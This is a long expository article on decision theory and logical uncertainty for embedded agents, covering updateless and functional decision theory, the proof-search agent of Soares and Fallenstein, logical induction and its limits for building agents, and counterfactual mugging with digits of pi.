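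This gives the right answer because a person who understood the problem drew the arrows. Nobody knows how to derive such a graph from a description of the world. A procedure would have to recognise the agent's algorithm even if the opponent's program were scrambled or written in another programming language. It would also have to handle an opponent that matches the agent's choice 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, which a search for exact copies would miss. There is also no rule for how a change at one node affects algorithms that never refer to it, such as an opponent that relies on its own rough model of the agent.

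The other attempt replaces the graph with a search for proofs. The environment is a program, E, which contains the agent somewhere. The agent ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome in turn, it goes through its actions, looking for a proof that if it takes that action, E returns that outcome. It takes the first action for which it finds a proof. In the prisoner's dilemma, it starts with a payoff of 3, which it cannot prove for either action. It then proves that cooperating leads to 2, so it cooperates. The agent doesn't need to be told where its copies are, because any proof about what E returns must account for them.

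Searching from the best outcome downwards also protects the agent from the five-and-ten mistake. Suppose the axioms implied that the agent never takes some action. By the principle of explosion, they would also imply that taking it leads to the best outcome. The agent would find a proof of this in the first round and take the action, contradicting the axioms, unless it had already found another action that guaranteed the best outcome. In the five-and-ten problem, by contrast, a spurious proof makes an option look bad, so the agent rejects the option and never contradicts the proof.

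The method loses this protection when it judges another program. Soares and Fallenstein considered a program that always returns "low", where "low", "medium" and "high" lead to outcomes of 1, 2 and 3. The axioms prove that this program never returns "medium", so they also prove that if it did, the outcome would be 3. If the search tries "medium" before "high", it reports "medium" as the best choice. This is a problem because a definition of good decisions should be able to assess agents other than the one applying it.

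The method also finds nothing when no proof exists, for example when outcomes depend on chance or when other agents are searching for proofs about what this one will do. To deal with chance, it would have to calculate expected utility conditional on each action, but all except one of those actions have probability 0. Soares and Fallenstein thought it plausible that a better account of logical uncertainty would help, but they were not sure that a satisfactory general method exists.

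### How far does one choice settle another?

In the easy case, two identical programs receive identical inputs and must return the same output. Armstrong's linkings between copies rely on this. If one copy gets a red hat and the other a blue one, they are running the same program on different inputs, and logic no longer guarantees that they will choose alike.

The agent's best choice can depend on how closely the choices match. Suppose an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma makes the same choice as the agent with probability *r*, whichever choice that is. Cooperating is then worth 2*r* and defecting is worth *r* + 3(1 − *r*) = 3 − 2*r*, so cooperating is better if *r* is above 3/4. The opponent that copies the agent 80% of the time meets this condition, as would programmers who could predict an AI system's choice with 90% accuracy and responded in kind.

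These examples give *r*. An agent facing a program that usually reaches the same conclusions by a different method has to work out *r* itself, and counting past agreements is not enough. The two may have agreed because the same person wrote their training data, and if the agent departed from its usual choice, the other program might not follow. *Embedded Agency* suggests that an agent's control over similar agents should drop sharply as they become less similar, but leaves open how this would work.

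Humans are in a worse position than Dai's algorithm. The algorithm treats the agent's code and inputs as strings of symbols, so the link between two agents is at least a well-defined mathematical question. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* points out that people cannot access their own code and inputs in this way. A person can ask what to expect of others given that her brain does whatever it does when it decides to cooperate, but this is a vaguer question about a physical process.

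In 2009 Dai said that UDT seemed to solve every case of time inconsistency in problems with a single agent. Problems with several agents, he wrote, still needed a theory of logical uncertainty that would say how the agents' computations are correlated. A sceptic in the same discussion had posed a game in which player A can cheat player B, and B can then punish A at some loss to itself. Dai answered that if A can predict B, then B should be the kind of agent that punishes, because this makes A less likely to cheat. But he added that A can reason in the same way and resolve to cheat whatever it predicts, expecting B to foresee this and realise that punishment would be pointless. Since both players can reason this way, UDT does not determine which of them gives way.

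Even when the correlations are clear, they can work against the agents that rely on them. Suppose 95% of a population follow UDT and 5% follow CDT, nobody can tell who is who, and pairs drawn at random play the prisoner's dilemma once. The updateless agents cooperate and average 0.95 × 2 = 1.90. The CDT agents defect and average 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 1 = 2.90. The updateless agents are not making a mistake by their own standards, since they would get only 1 each if they all defected. But someone adding a single agent to this population would do better to build a CDT agent, and if everyone who built agents thought this way, every agent would get 1. The builders face a prisoner's dilemma too, and what they should do depends on how far their choices are correlated.

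### Functional decision theory

The best-known theory of this kind is functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed in *Functional Decision Theory*. Under FDT, an agent should ask which output of its decision function would yield the best outcome. They called the link between an agent and its predictor subjunctive dependence, which holds when two physical systems compute the same function. Two working calculators will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, so anyone who sees one result can infer the other. A predictor that models the agent is linked to it in the same way. A gene that causes both cancer and a taste for smoking is not, because it does not compute anything about the agent's decision. A follower of FDT therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem but still smokes.

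Formally, FDT uses the graph approach and assumes the graph is given. CDT takes a causal graph and changes the node for the agent's physical act, while FDT takes a graph that includes logical connections and changes the node for the output of the FDT algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares explained that without such a graph they would need an operation that supposes a logical sentence is true, and that it is unclear how to define one. They called discovering the structure of these logical connections "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT.

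Like UDT, FDT can recommend acts that look bad once the agent knows its situation. Suppose a blackmailer demands $1,000 by letter and threatens to publish something that would cost the agent $1,000,000, but sends the letter only after predicting that the agent will pay. A follower of FDT refuses even after receiving the letter, because agents who refuse rarely receive one. If the blackmailer wrongly predicts payment from 0.09% of refusers, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000. Above an error rate of 0.1%, FDT recommends paying.

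The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a journal that rejected it, and published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He thought it insane to refuse a demand for $1 when the alternative is ruin, since someone who has received the threat can no longer choose not to be blackmailed. In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, Heighn answered another critic's version of this case. He argued that the agent's decision is first made in the blackmailer's prediction, so an agent who would refuse is almost never blackmailed. The disagreement over paying Omega is the same, and Schwarz granted that neither side could prove its judgement from neutral premises.

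His objections to the machinery do not depend on that disagreement. Yudkowsky and Soares had argued that the lack of a theory of impossible suppositions is a technical difficulty, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two) were false. Schwarz replied that when mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept everything that follows, including contradictions. By that standard, if FDT recommended taking two boxes, the second box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars and a round square. The twin prime example has another weakness. Nobody yet knows whether the conjecture is true, so the example shows that people can reason about an unsettled statement, whereas FDT needs a way to reason from one that the agent may know to be false.

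Schwarz also observed that an agent making such a supposition would still be certain of basic arithmetic, and basic arithmetic implies that the supposition is false. The agent's beliefs would then break the rules of probability, so Yudkowsky and Soares were wrong to claim that they could simply borrow a theorem that derives expected utility from rational preferences. This is a gap in their argument, but the problem is not specific to FDT, because anyone who gives a probability of 1/2 to a claim about an uncomputed digit of pi breaks the same rules.

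He suggested that the agent instead suppose something possible, that it is the kind of agent that takes one box. This works well if the predictor has examined the agent, because a different kind of agent would have given the predictor different evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar idea, in which the agent imagines using another decision function. They rejected it because the agent would also have to imagine that everyone who predicts its actual function expects the other function's output. Their objection is strongest for a twin that someone built separately, because the twin would be the same even if the agent were of a different kind.

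The two sides have argued most about Schwarz's *Procreation*. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist in misery than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father followed FDT and faced the same choice. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, so FDT tells him to have them, and he ends up worse off than a follower of CDT. Heighn, in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3*, replied that people in the example are punished for following FDT, not for what they decide, because the father follows FDT whichever theory the son uses. The opposing debater answered that the son could have followed CDT. Others have doubted that father and son face the same choice, since the father's existence did not depend on the decision in the same way unless the pattern goes back through every generation. Schwarz said he had stipulated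 only that the son has reason to believe they face the same choice. Settling the case requires knowing how far the son's decision determines the father's, which FDT takes as given.

Yudkowsky and Soares claimed that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. They acknowledged having no formal definition of fairness. Schwarz replied that a follower of CDT would not count Newcomb's problem as fair, because the payoff also depends on what is already in the box.

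Schwarz thought that an engineer could get most of FDT's benefits by building a CDT agent that cares about others, since situations like Newcomb's problem practically never arise. A commenter then described an aircraft that has three identical autopilots and follows the majority when they disagree. One autopilot's command makes no difference while the other two are working, so a CDT calculation depends entirely on the rare cases in which another has failed. The best course in those cases is to land at the nearest airport, so the aircraft might never complete a journey. Schwarz answered that each autopilot should decide as if it were alone. But he found a version with three human pilots perplexing, and conceded that it seemed to be a Newcomb-type problem that is relatively easy to set up.

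### Probability and counterfactuals

When Dai said the missing ingredient was logical uncertainty, another participant in the discussion objected that framing it as uncertainty obscured the question, and preferred to look for a logical theory of how processes interact. The objection was partly right, but so was Dai's view that asking how two agents are correlated is the same type of question as asking what probability to give P = NP.

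Suppose an agent has not yet worked out what it or a similar program will do. It thinks it 45% likely that both will cooperate, 45% likely that both will defect, 5% likely that only it will cooperate, and 5% likely that only the other program will. The chance that the other program cooperates, given that the agent does, is then 0.45/0.50 = 90%. This part of the problem is about probability, and a theory that assigned sensible probabilities to unfinished calculations would supply these numbers, whether the other program is a near-copy of the agent or a rough predictor of it.

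If the agent then proves that it will defect, both figures for its cooperating fall to zero, and it can no longer calculate what cooperating would have achieved. That is a question about counterfactuals, and so is whether a correlation comes from something the agent's choice settles or only from a shared background, like the gene in the smoking case. The agent that goes right only when a cosmic ray has struck it has good probabilities but no useful estimate of what would happen if it took the right-hand path while working properly.

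## How much of the gap does logical induction fill?

Philosophers looked for a way to assign probabilities to unproven mathematical statements long before anyone needed one for updateless choice. In 1967, Ian Hacking proposed that the rule "if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A" should apply to a reasoner only once she has proven that A implies B. She then doesn't need to be logically omniscient, but the proposal doesn't specify what she should believe before she has a proof.

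Daniel Garber came to the problem of logical uncertainty in 1983 through the history of science. Astronomers already knew of an anomaly in Mercury's orbit when Einstein's general relativity explained it, and physicists counted the anomaly as strong evidence for the theory. A Bayesian can't count it this way, because conditioning on a fact she already knows doesn't change her probabilities. Garber proposed that the physicists had learned a logical fact, namely that the theory implied the anomaly. Ellery Eells found flaws in Garber's proposal in 1990.

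In 1964, Haim Gaifman asked what a reasoner with unlimited time should end up believing. Her probabilities should be consistent with one another, and her confidence that every number has some property should be the limit of her confidence that the first *n* numbers have it. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) examined what these conditions require. In the version that Gaifman developed with Marc Snir, every truth of arithmetic has probability 1. A formula of arithmetic that defined the probabilities would therefore also define arithmetical truth, and Alfred Tarski proved that no formula can do that. The most natural way to weaken the conditions makes the probabilities definable, but no program can compute them. A program can only publish provisional probabilities and keep revising them.

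### Prices for statements

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) takes this route, treating each mathematical statement as a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Every day, a program sets a price for each share, and that price serves as the reasoner's probability for the statement. A second program, the deductive process, publishes a growing list of proven statements. On day *n* the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most *n* characters.

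A trader is a program that places orders in response to the prices so far. It must compute its strategy for day *n* in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*¹⁰. It has more time each day, but not enough to keep up with calculations whose length grows exponentially.

Some statements will never be proven or refuted, so traders may hold shares that never pay out. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore valued a trader's holdings in every "world" still possible on a given day. A world labels statements true or false in a way that respects words such as "not" and "or", and it remains possible as long as it agrees with the published list. A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings in these worlds never falls below some fixed level but can rise without limit. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market, and a sequence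 of prices that meets it is called a logical inductor.

Suppose a market charges $0.30 for a share in the statement that the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of pi is even, and $0.30 for a share in its negation. A trader buys one of each for $0.60. Exactly one of the statements must be true, so the pair is worth $1 and the trader gains $0.40 without knowing the digit. If the prices never change, the trader can repeat this every day and gain without limit while never risking a loss, so the market fails the criterion. If each share were priced at $0.70, the trader would instead sell both for $1.40 and owe only $1. A market that charged $0.30 for a thousand days and then corrected its prices would lose $400 to this trader but could still meet the criterion, because the loss is finite.

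The logical induction criterion is a weaker version of the sure-loss argument for the probability axioms. A reasoner can pay 50 cents for a bet that a digit is even, when it is in fact odd, without violating the criterion. The reasoner violates it only if an efficient trader can keep profiting from such mistakes forever.

### How the algorithm finds the prices

Setting the prices looks circular, since the orders depend on the prices and the prices have to anticipate the orders. It would be impossible without some restriction on traders. For example, a statement could be true exactly if its own price today is below 0.5. A trader who buys it at any price below 0.5 and sells it at any other price would profit at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore required orders to vary continuously with prices. A trader who buys at 0.4 and sells at 0.6 must then do nothing at some price in between.

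Suppose a statement has price *p*. One trader orders 3 × (0.8 − *p*) shares of it and another orders 0.4 − *p*, where a negative order is a sale. At a price of 0.7, the first buys 0.3 of a share and the second sells 0.3, so the orders cancel and the market cannot lose to the pair. The algorithm sets prices in this way for all traders and all the statements they trade.

1. It lists every efficient trader and lets the *k*th one join on day *k*.
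2. It makes a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget *b*, and scales down the copy's orders so that it cannot lose more than *b* dollars in any world that is still possible. It then multiplies the copy's orders by 2<sup>−*k*−*b*</sup> and adds all the orders together.
3. It searches for prices at which the combined order can gain almost nothing in any world.

Suitable prices exist by L. E. J. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Consider an adjustment that raises the price of each statement by the number of shares the combined order would buy, lowers it by the number it would sell, and keeps the result between 0 and 1. This adjustment is continuous, so the theorem implies that it leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, for each statement, the combined order makes no trade, buys at $1, or sells at $0, and none of these can make a profit. The algorithm uses fractions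 close enough to those prices that the combined order gains at most 2<sup>−*n*</sup> dollars on day *n*, which adds up to at most $1 over all time.

The budgets ensure that this protects the market against each trader separately, because one trader's unlimited losses could otherwise offset another's unlimited gains. With the budgets, all the copies together can lose at most $2. If any trader exploited the market, one of its copies would too, and the combined order would gain without limit. But the combined order gains less than $1 in total, so no trader exploits the market.

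### What follows from the criterion

To prove that a logical inductor has some good property, Garrabrant and colleagues typically described a trader that would exploit any market without it. If the price of a statement kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could buy low and sell high, gaining at least $0.20 each time. The price of every statement therefore converges. Similar arguments show that the limiting prices are consistent with one another. Theorems end up at 1, refutable statements at 0, and if one statement implies another, the first statement's limiting price is no higher than the second's.

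A program that listed proofs and gave each theorem a probability of 1 once it found a proof would also get the theorems right in the end, but logical inductors can do so before the proofs are found. For example, a slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although nobody can prove this in general. Each statement "on input *n* the output is 0, 1 or 2" is then a theorem that is easy to write down and can be proved by running the program, which may take an extremely long time. The price of the *n*th statement on day *n* approaches 1 as *n* grows, however far the market is from being able to run the program. If the price kept dropping to 0.9, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the proof and collect $1.

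Some sequences have no pattern that a trader can find in time. For example, each statement in a sequence might say that a particular digit of pi is a 7, with the positions increasing too quickly for anyone to compute the digits in time. If no strategy available to the traders can pick out positions where 7s are more or less common than one in ten, the price of the *n*th statement on day *n* approaches 0.1. By the same reasoning, the price of statements that such digits are even approaches 1/2, the answer that standard probability theory could not justify.

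Logical inductors are also calibrated in a limited sense. Suppose a logical inductor assigns prices near 0.8 to infinitely many statements in a sequence, and the axioms settle the truth of every statement in that sequence. If the proportion of true statements among those priced near 0.8 converges, it converges to about 80%. But it may not converge. Garrabrant and colleagues imagined blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more statements, where a single unpredictable digit decides the truth of a whole block. A price of 0.5 is right for each statement, but after a block of a billion true statements, the prices look badly calibrated because most of the statements so far have been true.

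The market also prices statements about its own prices. A statement that is true exactly if its price on day *n* is below 0.8 gets a price that approaches 0.8, so close that no trader can tell which side it will fall on. Logical inductors have a form of self-trust. Roughly, conditional on the market later giving a statement a probability above 95%, its current probability for that statement is at least about 95%. The mathematicians Kurt Gödel, Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser showed that systems of formal proof can't have strong forms of self-trust.

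Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17 properties that writers on the subject had wanted. They designed the algorithm to have two of these, computability and safety from efficient exploitation, and proved that ten others follow. That is good evidence that the criterion captures something about mathematical reasoning, although several of the ten hold only approximately or in the limit. The algorithm does not satisfy Gaifman's condition on universal statements, and no computable method that is consistent in the limit can. If a statement about all numbers is true but unprovable, the probability the algorithm assigns to it stays below 1 even after every instance has been confirmed.

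### What the guarantees leave open

All these theorems are about what happens eventually. Someone could replace the first million days of a logical inductor's prices with arbitrary numbers, and the result would still be a logical inductor. The theorem about digits therefore doesn't determine what price to put on the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit today.

There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could name, for every theorem, a day after which its price would stay above any chosen level short of 1. An unprovable statement's limiting price is below 1, so its price would eventually fail to stay above one of these levels after the named day. This would never happen to a theorem's price. Running this check alongside a search for proofs would therefore decide whether any given statement is a theorem, which Church and Turing showed to be impossible.

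The algorithm is also far too slow to use. It finds prices by brute force, testing each candidate set of prices against every way of labelling that day's traded statements true or false, and each additional statement doubles the number of labellings. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory also puts no upper limit on what a reasoner with bounded resources can achieve and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a particular task needs.

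These limits apply to a solution to only one of the three problems. Soares and Fallenstein list decision theory and logical uncertainty as separate problems in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda from the institute where Garrabrant and his colleagues worked. The logical induction criterion does not refer to an agent's options or to its place among observers, and nobody had to settle Newcomb's problem or Sleeping Beauty to find it. Decision theory therefore mostly depends on logical uncertainty rather than the reverse, since UDT needs probabilities for unfinished calculations and a theory of those probabilities can be built without UDT. The exception is another of the 17 properties, that a good reasoner should give sensible answers about what would follow from something false. Garrabrant and colleagues called the status of this property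 unclear, and Dai's algorithm needs it more than any of the others.

### Choosing with a logical inductor

A logical inductor can help with the part of Dai's "mathematical intuition subroutine" that concerns probability, such as estimating how likely a similar program is to cooperate. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, introduces logical induction as one answer to a related problem. Some programs in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate only if they can prove, within a fixed amount of computation, that the other player will cooperate. A proof slightly too long to find has the same effect on such a program as no evidence at all, whereas a logical inductor can assign an unproved statement a price that reflects its confidence in that statement.

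The obvious way to build an agent is to have it use a logical inductor's prices to estimate the utility of each option, conditional on choosing it, and then take the option with the highest estimate. Garrabrant (2017) showed in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* that this fails even in the five-and-ten problem. Suppose one trader starts with most of the market's wealth. It bets that if the agent takes the $5, it will get $5, and that if the agent takes the $10, it will get nothing. Each bet is cancelled if its condition turns out to be false. The agent estimates that the $5 is better and takes it, so the trader wins or breaks even on its bets about the $5, and its bets about the $10 are cancelled. This repeats every day, so the agent takes the $5 forever, even though the prices satisfy the logical induction criterion.

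A commenter on Garrabrant's post noted that the agent would choose correctly in this simple case if the market gave probability 1 to everything already proven, because the value of each bill is easy to prove. But the example stands for harder problems, in which the agent cannot prove what its options lead to and has to generalise from experience. Another commenter suggested giving extra money to traders who bet that each option has some chance of being taken. This would not bankrupt the misleading trader, which loses money only if the agent actually takes the $10.

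Garrabrant also considered exploration, in which the agent takes any option that the market gives it less than some small probability ε of choosing. The agent then takes the $10 nearly every time. But exploring a disastrous option even rarely could be ruinous. A random trial can also have different effects from a deliberate choice, as with the would-be security guard. Suppose the agent receives its chosen bill plus $100 multiplied by the probability that the market gave to its taking the $5. An agent that reliably took the $5 would end up with about $105. But that probability is already fixed when the agent chooses, and the market can't predict when the agent will explore, so in every exploration taking the $10 appears to pay $5 more. The agent learns to take the $10 and ends up with little more than $10.

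For the same reason, an exploring agent learns to defect against an equally powerful program designed to imitate it. The other program fails to predict the agent's occasional random defections, so they score better than cooperating, and the agent comes to defect regularly. The other program then learns to predict this and defects too, but the agent never treats that defection as a result of its own.

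Several people have tried to get better estimates from the same machinery. In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen described a design in which an agent learns from what earlier agents in a series did and from what various traders predicted. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, a self-described brain-dump, argues that conditional probabilities, which EDT uses, give the right counterfactuals, because a bookmaker can exploit any agent whose expectations about what an option would lead to differ from its expectations conditional on taking that option. But Garrabrant's agent did use conditional expectations, and it was misled because it had no data about the option it never took. The post also accepts that EDT agents do silly things in Troll Bridge, a problem in which a troll blows up a bridge if an agent crosses it because of faulty reasoning. The agent can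 talk itself into believing that any crossing would show its reasoning to be faulty, so it never crosses.

### Learning which promises to trust

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids logical counterfactuals. Its agent faces a long series of choices. Each time, it picks an option, estimates the reward, and then sees the actual reward, a number between 0 and 1. The theory does not define the reward the other options would have given. The agent is compared with a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and estimates its reward. The paper defines an agent as rational if it meets two conditions.

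- In the long run, its average estimate is not higher than its average reward.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have tried that hypothesis's recommendations often enough to discredit it. Specifically, the total by which the hypothesis has fallen short of its promises in those trials must grow without limit.

Let the $5 bill be worth 0.5 and the $10 bill 1. One hypothesis recommends the $10 and promises a reward of 1. An agent that always takes the $5 and estimates 0.5 has never tried this recommendation, so it has no grounds for rejecting the hypothesis. If the agent does try it, it gets exactly the promised reward. The agent can therefore reject the hypothesis only finitely many times, after which its estimate must be 1. To avoid overestimating, it must also earn 1 on average, so it must almost always take the $10.

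The same argument leads the agent to take one box in a repeated Newcomb's problem, because a hypothesis that recommends one box and predicts the million turns out to be correct. It also works in a case where one option pays 0.5 and the other pays 1 if the agent's own program takes the first option, but 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent would know which option it was going to take, and would then prefer the other. An agent that meets the two conditions learns to take the 0.5.

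Such an agent can be built with an auction. Hypotheses bid for control of each choice, and none can bid more than its wealth. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that bids too much runs out of money. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so it can eventually bid again. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it judges, and Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, apart from trivial cases, the same amount isn't enough.

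This goes a long way towards removing Garrabrant's first obstacle, but the agent must keep testing hypotheses that overestimate its rewards, and a guarantee about long-run averages doesn't protect it from a fatal test. The theory also doesn't determine what happens when two such agents meet. In the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as in the match between identical programs, they can learn to cooperate in every round. They can also settle into a pattern where one always cooperates and the other defects in 40% of rounds, for average payoffs of 1.2 and 2.4 respectively. The theory allows almost any pattern in which both players average more than the 1 they could secure by defecting.

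The agent also judges each choice by the reward that follows it. If Omega repeatedly asked it for $100, a hypothesis that recommended refusing would correctly predict a reward of $100 every time, and the agent would learn to refuse. An updateless agent pays because it evaluates policies with the probabilities it had before the coin landed. Garrabrant's second obstacle is that a logical inductor's probabilities do not come from a fixed prior that an agent could return to.

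## What changes when the coin is a mathematical fact?

For an ordinary bet, almost nothing changes. Someone who cannot compute a distant digit of pi should pay as much for a bet that it is even as for a bet that a fair coin lands heads. *What's the deal with logical uncertainty* defends this by noting that once a coin has landed, one of the two outcomes is also false. If it were absurd to give probability 1/2 to a false statement about pi, it would be just as absurd for a landed coin hidden under someone's hand. A commenter under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* imagined an everyday fact locked in a safe whose combination is the answer to a mathematical problem. Not knowing what is in the safe then feels exactly like not knowing the answer.

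Using a mathematical fact as the coin makes a difference when a payoff depends on what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way, as in counterfactual mugging.

### Mugging with a digit of pi

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Nesov replaced the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. Omega reports that this digit is 8, which is even, and asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on an even digit. Someone who pays after a coin toss can tell herself that the coin could have landed the other way, but there is no possible world in which this digit is odd. Nesov thought that this contrast rested on a false intuition about what "could" means, and that the two muggings are essentially the same.

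He and Dai had already argued about the case in the discussion under *Torture vs Dust vs the Presumptuous Philosopher*. Dai considered an agent that cannot compute the digit now but will be able to later. He thought it should plan to pay only if it finds that the digit is odd. If the digit is even, Omega asks for the money and the agent keeps it. If the digit is odd, Omega predicts the agent by running its program, the program computes the digit and pays, so Omega hands over the $10,000. This plan fails with a coin, because a simulated agent learns the result of the toss only from Omega.

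Nesov replied that Omega finds the part of the program that computes the parity, replaces the result with "even", and runs the rest to work out what the agent would do if the digit were even. He called this surgery. Dai's agent refuses to pay in the altered run, so it gets nothing when the digit is odd.

| Policy | Digit is even | Digit is odd, Omega runs the program as it is | Digit is odd, Omega alters the program first |
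|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$10,000 |
| Always refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Pay only if the digit is odd | $0 | +$10,000 | $0 |

The right policy therefore depends on which calculation Omega does, and it is unclear whether the surgery always makes sense. A commenter asked whether Nesov would still pay if Omega replaced the digit with the number 0, and if so, how anyone could compute what an agent would do if 0 were odd. The commenter concluded that there is no objective answer to what a program would do if a false mathematical statement were true. Omega's answer would depend on its own code, and an agent that knew the code would rewrite itself to suit it, so no way of deciding would be reflectively consistent for every such problem.

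Nesov answered that knowledge of the digit enters the agent's program at one place, so its effects can be traced. Whether 0 is even affects far more of the program, which makes the surgery harder, but he thought the same idea applied. Another commenter showed that the effects depend on the program by asking what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. Someone who multiplies in columns gets 38, but someone who multiplies in binary never uses the fact that 3 × 3 is 9 and still gets 39.

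Other definitions avoid the surgery. Omega could predict what the agent would do if someone *told* it that the digit was even. This has an objective answer, since Omega only has to run the agent's program on that message. The method works if the agent cannot check the digit, but an agent that can would notice that the message was false. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* suggests comparing proofs. If the digit is odd, then "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" are both provable, because a false condition implies anything. Omega would accept whichever has the shorter proof. For a simple agent that always pays, the first statement has a short proof that doesn't involve pi. But if the digit were as easy to work out as 1 + 1, both proofs would be short, and Omega would learn little about the agent from comparing them.

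Dai proposed a way for the agent to pay without imagining an impossible world. Under Nesov's surgery, an agent that computes "even" cannot tell whether the digit is even or whether it is the altered copy in Omega's test, so it should act as if it did not know the digit's parity. This gives the result Nesov wanted, but the agent has to doubt its own arithmetic whenever somebody might be predicting it in this way.

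Nobody chooses how a fair coin lands, but Omega could look up the digits of pi in advance and play only with even ones, in which case anyone with a policy of paying would lose $100 every time. Nesov ruled this out by stipulating that Omega's decision to play doesn't depend on the digit. He also suggested treating the position of the digit as randomly drawn, which makes the analogy with a coin exact by reintroducing chance.

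### How much mathematics does the agent start with?

Grant that Omega is fair and that its prediction is well defined. Let *q* be the probability that the agent's starting point gives to the digit being odd. A policy of paying is then worth

10,000*q* − 100(1 − *q*),

which is positive when *q* is above about 1%. An agent whose starting point includes no information about the digit has *q* = 1/2, so it pays. An agent whose starting point already includes the digit has *q* = 0, so it refuses. Both agents are updateless, since neither revises the probabilities it started with. They differ only in how much mathematics they had at the start.

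For a coin, the natural starting point is the moment before the toss. A digit of pi has no such moment, so the agent has to start from some state of its own knowledge, and there are many to choose from. A textbook Bayesian's prior gives probability 1 to every theorem, so an agent starting from it would refuse every mugging of this type. An agent that started with no mathematics could not calculate that paying is worth anything. Between these extremes, an agent could start from the multiplication tables, the first thousand digits of pi, or whatever its programmers knew.

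*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gives an argument for starting early. Suppose an AI that cannot compute the millionth digit of pi has to write a successor that can, and the successor will meet Omega. The AI only has to decide whether the successor should pay, and making it pay amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that treats unknown digits like coin flips will accept, so it will want its successor to pay even if the successor finds the digit as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4. By the standard of reflective consistency, the AI should therefore have a "logical prior", a fixed set of starting probabilities for mathematical statements. But then it would have to keep caring about worlds in which 2 + 2 = 5, and accept bargains that help its copies there.

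*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), which records discussions at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from the same tension. An agent too weak to compute the digit should agree to pay, but an agent that can easily compute it seems to have every reason to refuse, even though the weaker agent would have built the stronger one to pay.

One commenter argued for refusing because an updateless agent learns different things from a proof and a coin toss. UDT evaluates policies over a fixed collection of possible worlds. An agent that sees the coin learns only where it is in that collection, whereas a proof shows it what the collection contains. Learning some mathematics can therefore change the value of a policy, and the agent has to decide whether to use the earlier valuation or the later one. The commenter did not know how to balance the two valuations in general,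 but thought the agent should not pay in this puzzle.

Dai's own problem makes the earlier valuation more attractive. A machine that wants only paperclips controls a universe that can produce 10<sup>10</sup> paperclips or 10<sup>20</sup> staples. It has control because of the parity of a digit of pi. Had the parity been different, a machine that wants only staples would have controlled a universe that could produce 10<sup>10</sup> staples or 10<sup>20</sup> paperclips. Before either machine knew the digit, both would have gained by agreeing that whichever got control would serve the other. The paperclip machine would have exchanged a one-in-two chance of 10<sup>10</sup> paperclips for a one-in-two chance of 10<sup>20</sup>. Now that it knows the digit, it gains nothing by making staples. One commenter thought that it should make them anyway, because a large enough reality would contain many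 similar pairs with the roles reversed, whose staple machines would make paperclips in return. The bargain would then produce paperclips in worlds that exist, but this argument does not help if the problem stipulates that there is only one pair.

The case for a fixed logical prior is strongest for someone writing an AI, because what she knows at the time is an obvious starting point. One participant in the discussion thought logical priors were very likely right for that purpose, but noted that Dai was asking the harder question of which decision theory he himself should follow. A person who already knows the digit has no programmer whose ignorance of it she could use as her prior.

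### Observers who depend on a conjecture

Changing the coin to a digit makes less difference in the anthropic puzzles. Yudkowsky posed his puzzle with the green and red rooms using a digit of pi. If nobody can compute the digit, the plan of saying yes loses money on average, as it does with a coin. If the copies can compute it, they can plan to say yes only when most rooms are green, which gains 1/2 × 12 = 6 on average. An updateless agent would choose this plan, because nothing in the puzzle rewards it for what it would have done if the digit were different. In the mugging, unusually, the agent loses money by calculating the digit and acting on the result.

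The change also weakens one argument against Lewis's view of Sleeping Beauty. On that view, Beauty gives heads a probability of 2/3 once she learns that it is Monday, even if the fair coin has not yet been tossed. If a digit of pi replaces the coin, there is no future toss, so her 2/3 is about a fact that was already settled and conflicts with no known chance.

But anthropic reasoning also has the strange consequence that the colour of a room can be evidence about a digit of pi. In *Forcing Anthropics*, Yudkowsky imagined an experiment that depends on a binary digit of pi. If the digit is 1, a billion copies of a person wake in green rooms and one wakes in a red room. If it is 0, one copy wakes in a green room and a billion wake in red rooms. A copy who wakes in a red room and treats herself as a random member of the group concludes, at odds of a billion to one, that the digit is 0.

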